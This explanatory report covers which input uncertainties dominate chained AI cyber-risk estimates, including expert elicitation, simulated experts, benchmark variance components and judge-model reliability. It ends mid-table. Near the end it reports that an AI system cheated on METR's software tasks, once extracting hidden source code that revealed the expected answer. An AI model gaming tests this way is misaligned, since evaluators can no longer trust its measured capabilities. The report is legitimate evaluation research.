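# Which input uncertainties dominate the final risk estimate of a chained AI evaluation pipeline

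## What a chained AI risk estimate is and what it means for an input to dominate

A chained AI risk estimate measures the harm that an AI system might cause or help people cause. Analysts calculate it in stages, using the output of each stage as an input to the next. The first stage is an evaluation, a test that scores the system on a capability such as breaking into computers. Experts then estimate the effects of a system with that score, for instance how many attacks there would be, what share would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. Multiplying these quantities gives a single risk figure, often the expected damage per year.

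Every link in such a chain is uncertain. The score may measure the capability poorly, experts disagree about what it implies, and records of past attacks are sparse. Anyone who publishes or relies on the final figure has reason to ask which input contributes most to its uncertainty. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Its methods come from engineering and environmental modelling and are much older than AI risk models.

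### From a test score to damage per year

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly require extra safeguards when a system's capability score passes a threshold. This score does not measure harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks, because whether a higher score leads to harm depends on attackers, targets and defences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise treat the capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on its signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, although Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define them.

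The basic design comes from older fields. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, an American report on nuclear accidents, broke a reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. In computer security, the FAIR framework (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) splits risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. An AI chain keeps this structure and adds a step at the start, where analysts use the capability score as evidence for the values of the risk factors, the quantities they multiply to get the risk figure.

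A chained estimate might measure how much AI adds to the damage from ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand payment. An evaluator gives an AI system a series of hacking exercises in order of difficulty. The capability score is the hardest exercise the system solves reliably. Security specialists then estimate what criminals would do with a system this capable. They might expect 10 gangs to make 10 attempts each per year, with one attempt in four succeeding and each success costing the victim $1 million. That makes 100 attempts, 25 successes and $25 million of damage a year. They might expect the same gangs without AI to make 8 attempts each and succeed one time in ten, which comes to $8 million. The uplift, or the change due to AI, would be $17 million a year, a roughly threefold increase.

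These figures are made up, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built along these lines at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

### Distributions, simulation and two kinds of uncertainty

Nobody knows the exact value of any of the four numbers behind the $25 million estimate, so a careful analyst replaces each one with a probability distribution, which assigns a weight to each possible value. The mean of a distribution is its average, with each value counted by its weight, and the median is the value with half the weight on either side. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in the original units, dollars instead of squared dollars.

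The rest of this report mostly uses two families of distribution. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is always positive and has a long tail of high values, which suits counts and costs that people know only to within some factor. The median and the standard deviation of the logarithm (the log standard deviation, σ) determine the distribution. If σ is 1, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median; if σ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.6. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median by a factor of exp(σ²/2). *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) also uses independent lognormal distributions in a test model, for the yearly numbers of initiating events and the failure rates of components.

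A probability cannot exceed 1, so a lognormal distribution fits it badly. The beta distribution covers exactly the range from 0 to 1. It has two shape parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose it for the probabilities in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* partly because it can be heavily skewed towards either end and never produces an impossible value.

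Analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation to turn the input distributions into a distribution for the risk figure. A computer draws one random value from each input's distribution, multiplies the values and stores the product. After many thousands of repetitions, the stored products approximate the distribution of the risk figure. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call this step uncertainty analysis because it shows how uncertain the result is. Sensitivity analysis comes afterwards and divides that uncertainty among the inputs. However, economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on how robust a result is, so a chapter under that heading may contain no breakdown by input.

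It often helps to work on a log scale, using the logarithm of the risk figure. Logarithms turn products into sums, and when the terms of a sum are independent, their variances add. A doubling from $1 million to $2 million also counts the same as one from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Interpreting a risk estimate requires distinguishing chance variation from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose everyone knew that next year would bring exactly 100 attempts, each with an independent one-in-four chance of success. The number of successes would still be uncertain, with about a four-in-five chance of falling between 20 and 30, and no amount of study would remove this chance variation. Not knowing whether each attempt's chance of success is one in four or one in twenty is epistemic uncertainty, which better evidence could reduce.

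Nuclear risk models contain both chance variation and epistemic uncertainty. In guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the risk model itself describes chance events, while epistemic uncertainty concerns how analysts formulated the model. Muramatsu, Himi and Amagasa, who designed an uncertainty analysis for the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, explicitly separated the two, partly because mixing them might overstate the uncertainty of the result. Mixing them also obscures which inputs dominate, because chance accounts for a share of the variance that no research on any input could eliminate.

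In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues deal with this by simulating only epistemic uncertainty. Each draw represents one possible state of the world and gives the expected annual loss in that state. The spread of the draws therefore shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not the range within which next year's losses will fall. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the average probably understate the total risk when a few enormous attacks make up much of the harm.

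### Three meanings of "matters most"

People who ask which input matters most may want to know what makes the risk high. Nuclear engineers have importance measures that help find the parts of a plant with the greatest effect on safety, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) covers several of them. Risk achievement worth compares the plant's normal risk with its risk when a given component is out of action, and risk reduction worth compares the normal risk with the risk if that component never failed.

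In a chain that only multiplies, halving any factor halves the risk estimate, so every factor matters equally until somebody specifies how far each could change. In the ransomware illustration, going from no AI to AI multiplies attempts per gang by 1.25 and the probability of success by 2.5, while the number of gangs and the damage per success stay the same. Most of the uplift therefore comes from the probability of success. This doesn't show how well anyone knows that probability or any of the other inputs.

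The rest of this report is mainly about what makes the estimate uncertain, which is a different question. Finding the input that contributes most to the uncertainty is called factor prioritisation. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) presents it as a bet on which input, once fixed at its true value, would reduce the variance of the output most. Nobody knows the true value, so the calculation averages over the values the input might have. Sobol indices, a standard set of measures, express the result as a share of the variance, and an input dominates in this sense when its share is far larger than any other input's. The same calculations can identify inputs that contribute so little to the variance that the analyst can set each to a single value, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor fixing.

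An input can be large without adding uncertainty to the risk estimate. For example, a loss formula may multiply by the number of companies in a country. If a complete business register lists 2 million companies, that factor makes the estimate 2 million times larger but adds no uncertainty, because the number is known.

Dominance in this second sense therefore depends on what people believe about the inputs as well as on the formula. Experts who are too confident about the damage per attack will give it too narrow a distribution, which makes its share of the variance too small. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may also deliberately adjust the uncertainty of their inputs until the output falls in a more welcome range, and anyone judging a sensitivity analysis should check for suspiciously narrow or wide input ranges before looking at the ranking.

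An input can account for all the uncertainty in a risk estimate without affecting the decision. Suppose that a government can halve the ransomware losses with a programme that costs $2 million a year. Experts agree that there will be 25 successful attacks a year but disagree about whether each will cost $0.5 million or $2 million, so the annual loss is either $12.5 million or $50 million. Learning the cost per attack would remove the remaining uncertainty about the loss, but it would not change the decision, because the programme would save more than it costs in both cases. Decision theorists measure how much an input matters to a decision by its value of information, the expected gain from learning the input before choosing.

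The second and third questions also differ because some inputs cost more to measure than others. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) makes explicit that factor prioritisation identifies the input most worth measuring on the assumption that every input can be measured at the same cost. That assumption hardly holds for AI risk. An evaluator can rerun a hacking test in days, but criminal gangs do not publish how many attacks they attempt. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper recommends that evaluators spend their effort where the value of information is highest, and it proposes sensitivity analysis as one way to find where that is. This is a reasonable first approximation, especially when no particular decision is in view yet, but the answer to the second question does not automatically carry over to the third.

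### The running example

One small example is enough to show most of what can happen in a chain. It shortens the ransomware illustration to three risk factors:

R = N × p × H

R is the annual loss, N is the number of attempts per year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the loss per success. N combines the number of gangs and the number of attempts per gang. All the numbers are invented and don't describe a real threat.

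| Input | Distribution | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | lognormal, log standard deviation 0.5 | 100 | 113 | 44 to 228 |
| p, probability of success | Beta(1,3) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| H, loss per success | lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | $1 million | $1.65 million | $0.19 million to $5.2 million |

The distributions express only epistemic uncertainty, so R is the expected loss per year for given values of the inputs. Beta(1,3) puts less and less weight on higher probabilities, which fits an expert who thinks that most attempts fail but would not be astonished if half of them succeeded. The capability score does not appear in the formula because the three distributions already describe what experts believe after seeing it.

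The inputs are independent, meaning that learning the value of one would not change the estimates of the others. The mean of R is therefore the product of the input means, 113.3 × 0.25 × $1.649 million, or about $46.7 million. The median is far lower, at roughly $18 million, and the standard deviation is about $100 million, more than twice the mean. The single-number estimate of $25 million from the ransomware illustration matches neither the mean nor the median. The mean is higher than the median because a few combinations of many attempts, frequent success and costly damage pull up the mean but barely affect the median.

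Independence is assumed here for convenience. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models make the same assumption, and it is rarely justified. Attackers who see more of their attempts succeed have a reason to make more attempts, which would make N depend on p.

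## Writing down the chain and the uncertainty of each input

The analyst first draws the chain, lists every number that enters it from outside, decides which to hold fixed, and gives each of the others a distribution. These choices determine much of the ranking in advance, because an input that is left out or held fixed cannot contribute any variance. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, are a good example because their documentation covers most of these choices.

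### Drawing the chain

Murray and colleagues first narrowed cyber attacks to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. An amateur using phishing emails to redirect invoice payments is at one end of the range, and a state's best cyber unit stealing designs from an arms manufacturer is at the other. For each scenario, they calculate the expected annual damage by multiplying the same four risk factors as in the ransomware illustration (number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and damage per success).

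The probability of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps. These come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to the next. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Since the attacker has to succeed at every step, the step probabilities are multiplied. Each probability assumes success at the previous step. For example, an expert estimating the chance of encrypting a company's files should assume the attackers are already inside, or the difficulty of getting in will be counted twice.

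Some tactics split into several techniques. If the attacker needs all of them, their probabilities also multiply. If any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, the tactic's probability is the sum of the techniques' probabilities minus the overlap, so two independent techniques with chances of 40% and 30% give 58%. If the attacker can try only one, the probability depends on which one they pick.

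The best-documented scenario is a ransomware attack by a group of about ten criminals on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. Experts had to estimate ten inputs: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the probabilities for six steps, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

An input on such a list is often calculated from other inputs. For example, the baseline number of groups, without AI, is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues started from 700 criminals or gangs working with ransomware services. They took about 200 of these to be groups of the right kind, 40% of those to attack firms of this size, 40% of the remainder to both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of what was left to break in through a software flaw. The ends of the range use lower or higher shares but the same 700, even though that figure rests on assumed numbers of affiliates for eight services.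 Leaving out the uncertainty in the 700 makes the range too narrow. Combining several low shares at the low end makes it too wide, because they would rarely coincide if the shares were independent. An analyst can't tell from the three final numbers which error is larger, but could find out by listing the 700 and each share as separate inputs.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

Each uncertain input takes expert time to estimate. In the ransomware scenario, ten inputs at five levels of AI capability required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. Murray and colleagues reduced this work by not asking how AI would change any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without it.

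A probability cannot exceed 1, so a step's baseline probability limits how much AI could raise the risk estimate through that step alone.

| Attack step | Baseline probability | Largest possible multiplication of the risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 1.67 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 2.00 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 1.43 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 1.54 |
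| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 1.25 |
| Financial theft (getting the victim to pay) | 30% | 3.33 |
| Collection (gathering files to steal), not put to the experts | 90% | 1.11 |

At the 85% cutoff, AI could add at most 18% through one omitted step. That is small next to the other inputs, but the effects compound, so three omitted steps could together add 63%.

The cutoff also depends on the baseline being right. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of twelve step probabilities and inventing reasons for them before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. One of the changes cut the chance of successful collection from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three, which is mildly reassuring, though he knew in advance that some values might be false.

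A more general check before fixing an input at a single value is to divide the high end of its range by the low end. The ratio is 1.3 for collection (75% to 95%), 4.5 for execution (20% to 90%), and 40 for the number of groups, so fixing collection leaves out little of the uncertainty.

The capability score differs because several risk factors depend on it at once. In SaferAI's models, the score is the hardest task that the AI system can solve on a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. Each risk factor uses one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Murray and colleagues ran their simulations with the score fixed, once at the level of the best AI systems of the time and once at the top of the benchmarks.

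If the score is fixed, the sensitivity analysis shows only the uncertainty that would remain if the AI system's capability were known. The alternative is to assign probabilities to several scores, so that each draw of the score shifts every factor that depends on it. A developer may reasonably fix the score when assessing a system it has already tested, but that isn't justified when estimating the risk from next year's systems.

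### Asking experts

No dataset shows how crime changes with benchmark scores, so people have to supply both the estimates and the ranges. SaferAI first tried this on a small scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), which covered only the probability that a cybercrime group attacking a large American company succeeds in developing and deploying malware. Without AI, that probability was 25%. The experts saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI system could solve.

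The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI systems of the time and at 40 to 65% with one that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth task, three experts in one group settled on 55 to 60%, while the two remaining experts, in the other group, settled on 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a system. The second thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated problems, so results on them are weak evidence about real malware development. The five answers average 48%, which none of the experts gave. More precise testing of the AI system would not have closed the gap, because the experts disagreed about what the tests meant.

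The study was small, and some of the spread in answers came from its wording. Of twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread the study. Experts asked whether the AI system had to be able to solve the task once or every time. One expert put the chance of success on the easiest task at 75%, then lowered it to 30% after the discussion.

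The December study dealt with several of these problems. The question now specified an AI system that solves the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and the work took weeks instead of two hours. They estimated the ransomware scenario on their own, discussed their reasons in one online workshop, and then gave a second, final set of estimates.

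The experts' final answers differed far more on quantities, such as the number of groups, than on probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI would do, but Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities leave less room to disagree because they can't exceed 1. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every capability level. The simulation weights all nine experts equally, so each expert's answers, including any mistakes, count for a ninth of it.

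Consulting nine experts on all nine scenarios would have been too expensive, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight. They prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the role of five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. They ran only one round because a second had not improved the estimates in trials, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both the human and simulated experts had estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated quantities were up to 70% lower, and estimates varied less across the five roles than across the human experts. The quantities in the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and their ranges too narrow.

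### Turning four answers into a distribution

The March study recorded a single number per answer, which shows how far experts disagree but not how unsure each one is. In December each expert gave four numbers for every input and capability level: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within that range. The format comes from the IDEA protocol, a procedure for collecting expert judgements designed to reduce overconfidence.

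A person's confidence in a range determines which percentiles its two ends represent. At 90% confidence, the remaining 10% is split evenly, so the low end is the 5th percentile and the high end is the 95th. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode, the peak of the distribution, because people tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. A computer then searches for the distribution that best fits the two percentiles and the mode.

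The beta distribution, which they use for probabilities, has too few parameters to match a peak and two percentiles exactly, so the analyst has to choose which of the expert's answers to match only approximately. For example, the baseline for execution has a peak at 50% and percentiles at 20% and 90%. A beta distribution that peaks at exactly 50% is symmetric, and the closest one, roughly Beta(2.2, 2.2), puts the percentiles at 15% and 85%. Beta(2.5, 2) comes within about one percentage point of both percentiles but peaks at 60%.

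Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution for quantities because quantities have no natural upper limit. PERT is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a lower bound L to an upper bound U, and its mean is (L + 4m + U)/6, where m is the mode. They set m to the best guess and search for the L and U that best fit the percentiles, keeping L above zero.

For the baseline of 1, 10 and 40 ransomware groups, this gives a distribution from just above 0 to about 70. Its 95th percentile is close to 40, but its 5th percentile is nearly 3 instead of 1 because L cannot go any lower. Its mean is about 18, almost twice the best guess of 10.

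A lognormal distribution with the same two ends, 1 and 40, peaks near 2, so it fits the best guess badly, but it has no upper limit. Its log standard deviation is 1.12, against 0.84 for the PERT distribution, which makes its variance on the log scale about 1.8 times as large. The number of groups could therefore move up or down a ranking even if no expert changes an answer. Fitting each influential quantity with a second family of distributions takes little work and shows whether this happens.

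Fitting cannot correct a range that was wrong to begin with. Murray and colleagues looked for signs of wrong ranges by checking whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. Someone who knows they disagree with well-informed colleagues probably should give a wider range. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts' ranges were evidently more informative than others'.

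### Drawing every factor from the same expert

Each input has nine distributions, so the simulation needs a rule for combining them. For each draw, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and sample all the risk factors from that expert's distributions. This avoids mixing different experts' views within a draw.

The effect can be large. Suppose one expert is sure of 50 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, and another is sure of 200 attempts with a 40% chance. Drawing both factors from the same randomly chosen expert gives either 5 or 80 successes, with an average of 42.5. Choosing an expert separately for each factor adds two combinations that neither believes in, 50 attempts at 40% and 200 at 10%, each giving 20 successes. The average falls to about 31, and the variance on the log scale halves.

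When each expert's answers are kept together, which expert is right also becomes an input, and it is easy to overlook. In this example, learning the number of attempts would also reveal the probability of success, so the variance can't be clearly divided between the two factors. Storing the expert's identity with every draw lets the analyst separate the variance due to disagreement between experts from the variance within each expert's range.

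### Keeping chance variation out of the ranking

The fitted distributions should describe only experts' uncertainty about the average. Experts can easily mix in chance variation by widening the range for damage to cover swings from year to year. For example, Murray and colleagues collected figures showing that the average payout to partners of LockBit, a ransomware group, was about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. In their methodology paper, they explicitly prompt the simulated experts for uncertainty about the mean. The four standard questions for human experts cover only the plausible values of a quantity, so the description of the quantity has to make clear that it is an average.

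In the simulation, two nested loops keep chance variation and epistemic uncertainty apart. Murray and colleagues, who leave chance out of their own simulation, mention this design as a possible extension. For the running example, R = N × p × H, the procedure could be:

1. In the outer loop, draw one value each for N, p and H.
2. In the inner loop, keep these values and simulate many years. For each year, draw the number of successful attacks from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, with mean N × p. Draw a separate loss for each attack from a distribution with mean H, and add the losses up.
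3. Average the simulated years. The result approximates R for these values of the inputs. Store it together with N, p and H.
4. Go back to the first step and repeat several thousand times.
5. Carry out the sensitivity analysis on the stored averages, not on the individual years.

How much this matters depends on how common the attacks are. Suppose that losses from individual attacks follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. With about 28 successful attacks in an average year, chance accounts for only about 5% of the variance of a single year's loss, because most of the luck cancels out. If attempts were a hundred times rarer, chance would account for 85%. The average loss would be exactly as uncertain, relative to its size, as before, but N, p and H together would explain only 15% of the variance of a single year's loss. An analyst who ranked the inputs by their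 effect on single years might therefore conclude that there is little point in studying them, even though they matter just as much to the average loss.

The running example has a formula for the average, so the ranking doesn't need the inner loop. The loop is still useful to a decision-maker who wants the probability that next year's loss exceeds some amount. A chain without such a formula needs the inner loop, and the loop has to simulate enough years for chance variation to average out. With the rarer attacks, chance would still account for about 5% of the variance of the stored averages at 100 simulated years per draw.

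Murray and colleagues suggest that a distribution over capability scores can express uncertainty about what an AI system can do or represent attackers who use different systems. Uncertainty about a system belongs in the outer loop. If the distribution represents a known mix of systems, the analyst should average over it within each draw, because otherwise differences among attackers would appear in the ranking as uncertainty that better evidence could remove.

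## Uncertainty in the evaluation score

An analyst who puts a distribution over capability scores can base its width on the score's standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator repeated the whole measurement many times. The standard error that benchmark reports usually give is too small for this purpose because it covers only one or two of the sources of variation.

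| Source of uncertainty | What could have been different | Do more test items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Other questions of the same kind | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Another answer by the same system to the same question | Yes |
| Prompt wording | Another phrasing of the same instruction | Mostly no |
| Judge model | Another language model grading the answers | Mostly no |
| Test harness | Other software for running the system, with different memory or tools | No |
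| Scoring rule | Another convention for cheating or unfinished answers | No |

Judge models grade answers that can't be checked against an answer key, such as a reply to a dangerous request. A program can usually check the solution to a hacking exercise, so a chain built on such exercises has no judge error, but it still has the other five sources of uncertainty.

### A variance for each source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, splits a score into a sum of effects:

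score = overall mean + item + wording + judge + interactions + remainder

The item effect is positive for easy items, and the judge effect is positive for lenient judges. An item-by-judge interaction arises when a judge is lenient on some answers and harsh on others. Each effect has its own variance, called a variance component. If the effects are independent, the variance of an average over n items, w wordings and k judges is

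V(item)/n + V(wording)/w + V(judge)/k + V(item × wording)/(nw) + V(item × judge)/(nk) + V(wording × judge)/(wk) + V(remainder)/(nwk)

The item component of the score's uncertainty shrinks only when more items are used, the wording component only with more wordings, and the judge component only with more judges. Rerunning the system on the same item reduces only the part of the remaining uncertainty that comes from variation between runs.

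### Estimating the components from a pilot

The components come from a crossed pilot, in which every judge grades every answer under every wording. As an invented example with a single wording, suppose three judges each grade the same 30 answers from 0 to 100.

1. Average each judge's scores. The averages are 60, 70 and 80, so their variance is 100.
2. Average the three scores for each answer. The variance of these 30 averages is 500.
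3. From every score, subtract the judge's average and the answer's average, then add the overall average. The variance of what is left is 300.
4. Remove the part of each variance that comes from this remainder. Among the judge averages it is 300/30 = 10, which leaves a judge component of 90. Among the answer averages it is 300/3 = 100, which leaves an item component of 400.

An evaluator who then uses one judge and 30 answers gets a variance of 400/30 + 90 + 300/30, or about 113, and a standard error of 10.6 points. The usual calculation divides the variance of that one judge's scores, 700, by 30 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 4.8. It omits the judge component of 90 because a lenient judge raises all 30 scores together without changing their spread.

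Each judge in this pilot grades each answer once, so the remainder combines item-by-judge disagreement with run-to-run noise. Larger designs with one score per combination have the same limit. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) used 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of 300 writers, two tasks and 24 versions of the scoring software, and could not separate the highest-order interaction from error. The subtraction in the last step can also produce a negative variance, which analysts conventionally set to zero.

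Repeating the runs separates the two, provided each repeat produces a new judgment. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially identical because the service was returning stored replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

Small pilots give only rough estimates of the variance components. With three judges, an observed variance of 100 among their averages is compatible with a true value between about 27 and 4,000, if the averages follow a normal distribution. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies with 210 answers and three phrasings of the grading instruction. The estimates were right on average, but in one scenario the reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of the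 studies. A pilot is more dependable for identifying the largest component, so a careful analyst would use it to choose the design and try several values of the judge component in the chain.

### Where the variance lies

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this method to several benchmarks, including AILuminate, which tests whether AI systems respond safely to hazardous requests. He gave four systems 36 of its prompts and kept 141 responses. Three judge models graded each response under five wordings of the grading instruction, with eight repetitions.

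| Source | Share of the variance of the average safety score |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge disagreement | 12.4% |
| Every other component | below 5% each |

About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variance came from borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The three judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge, so no single judge was responsible for their large share.

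He also projected the standard error for other designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut it by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the design with one judge and one wording.

The results were different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that has an answer key and needs no judge. Differences between items within a subject category accounted for 72.2% of the variance, differences between categories for another 7.7%, and the wording terms together for 2.7%. The best use of a budget here was to add more questions. Running every question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the allocation based on the variance components.

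In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected variance is roughly 4.5 to 11 times the usual one. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary, though the finding is unfavorable to the benchmark. His sample was small and covered only English, so the exact shares may not apply to other evaluations.

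Item variance counts towards the score's uncertainty only if the score stands for performance beyond the benchmark's own questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Using 22 language models and three benchmarks, the report shows that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracy remains too uncertain to separate them.

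Real attacks involve tasks that aren't in the benchmark, which is a reason to use generalized accuracy in a risk chain. However, if the experts who translated the score into risk factors answered questions about the benchmark's specific tasks, their ranges may already include uncertainty about how those tasks differ from real attacks. Adding the full item variance would then count some of that uncertainty twice.

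Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to apply variance components to answers scored as right or wrong. The models separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Performance varied more between questions on word problems about small tables, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the task of judging logical arguments. Repeated runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

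### Why more items do not remove judge variance

In the formula for the variance of the average, the judge component is divided only by the number of judges. If the evaluator in the invented pilot went from 30 answers to 300 but kept the single judge, the true standard error would fall only from 10.6 to 9.6 points, while the usual calculation would show a fall from 4.8 to 1.5. The reported interval would be much narrower, but its centre would typically be almost as far from the truth as before.

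Messing had judge models decide comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording contained the right value only 78% of the time. For the AILuminate items, the judge and wording-by-judge terms together make up 56% of the variance. Adding items doesn't reduce these terms, so it could lower the standard error by at most a quarter.

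Using several judges reduces the error from any one judge's leniency, and *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this without increasing the number of gradings. In its experiment, five language models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and the same five models served as judges. With one judge and one answer per question, differences in the judges' leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score. The paper's method rotates the judges, so the first judge grades the first question, the second judge grades the second, and so on. Because each judge grades the same number of questions, the differences in leniency cancel out and only the panel's average leniency remains.

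The components that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6 give the following standard errors on the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10.

| Design for 80 questions | Calls to judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, chosen at random, grades everything | 80 | 0.66 |
| Five judges in rotation | 80 | 0.12 |
| All five judges grade every answer | 400 | 0.08 |
| Five judges in rotation, as a sample of all suitable judges | 80 | 0.35 |

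The last row applies the same data as the second to a broader question. Zhu and colleagues define the correct score as the average of these five judges, so differences among the judges add no uncertainty when all five contribute equally. An analyst who thinks five other judges would have been just as suitable must include a share of the judge variance. Messing's intervals include it, and he acknowledges that they are too wide when the panel is the target. For a risk chain, the narrower interval is defensible only if the experts' estimates refer to scores from the same panel.

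Anand approaches the problem from the side of comparison between AI systems. From about 350,000 judgments, he estimated how much of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between systems. With a single judge and unlimited items, this reliability approaches a ceiling:

V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

The system-by-judge term measures how much particular judges favour particular systems. The number of items does not appear in the formula for the reliability ceiling. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. Restricting the panel to six current models raised it to 0.80, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator says which judges were eligible.

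The grading method also affected reliability. In a matched comparison, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 when Anand replaced his general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, scale and reference answers. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can correct for this by presenting every pair in both orders.

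These reliability figures overstate how reliable scores are in a risk chain. When judges compare two systems, a judge who is harsh on everyone lowers both scores and the difference stays the same. A chain uses one system's absolute score, so the same harshness shifts the risk estimate. Judges who agree with each other can also share the same errors. On expert-rated article summaries, Anand raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding judges and items, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

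### When the analyst's choices outweigh sampling error

Unlike with items and judges, evaluators rarely try more than one harness or scoring rule, so a reader can't see how much the score varies with these choices. In Messing's MMLU analysis, one wording of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded that wording. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies as wrong, the wording terms would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

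METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered a larger version of this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

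| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
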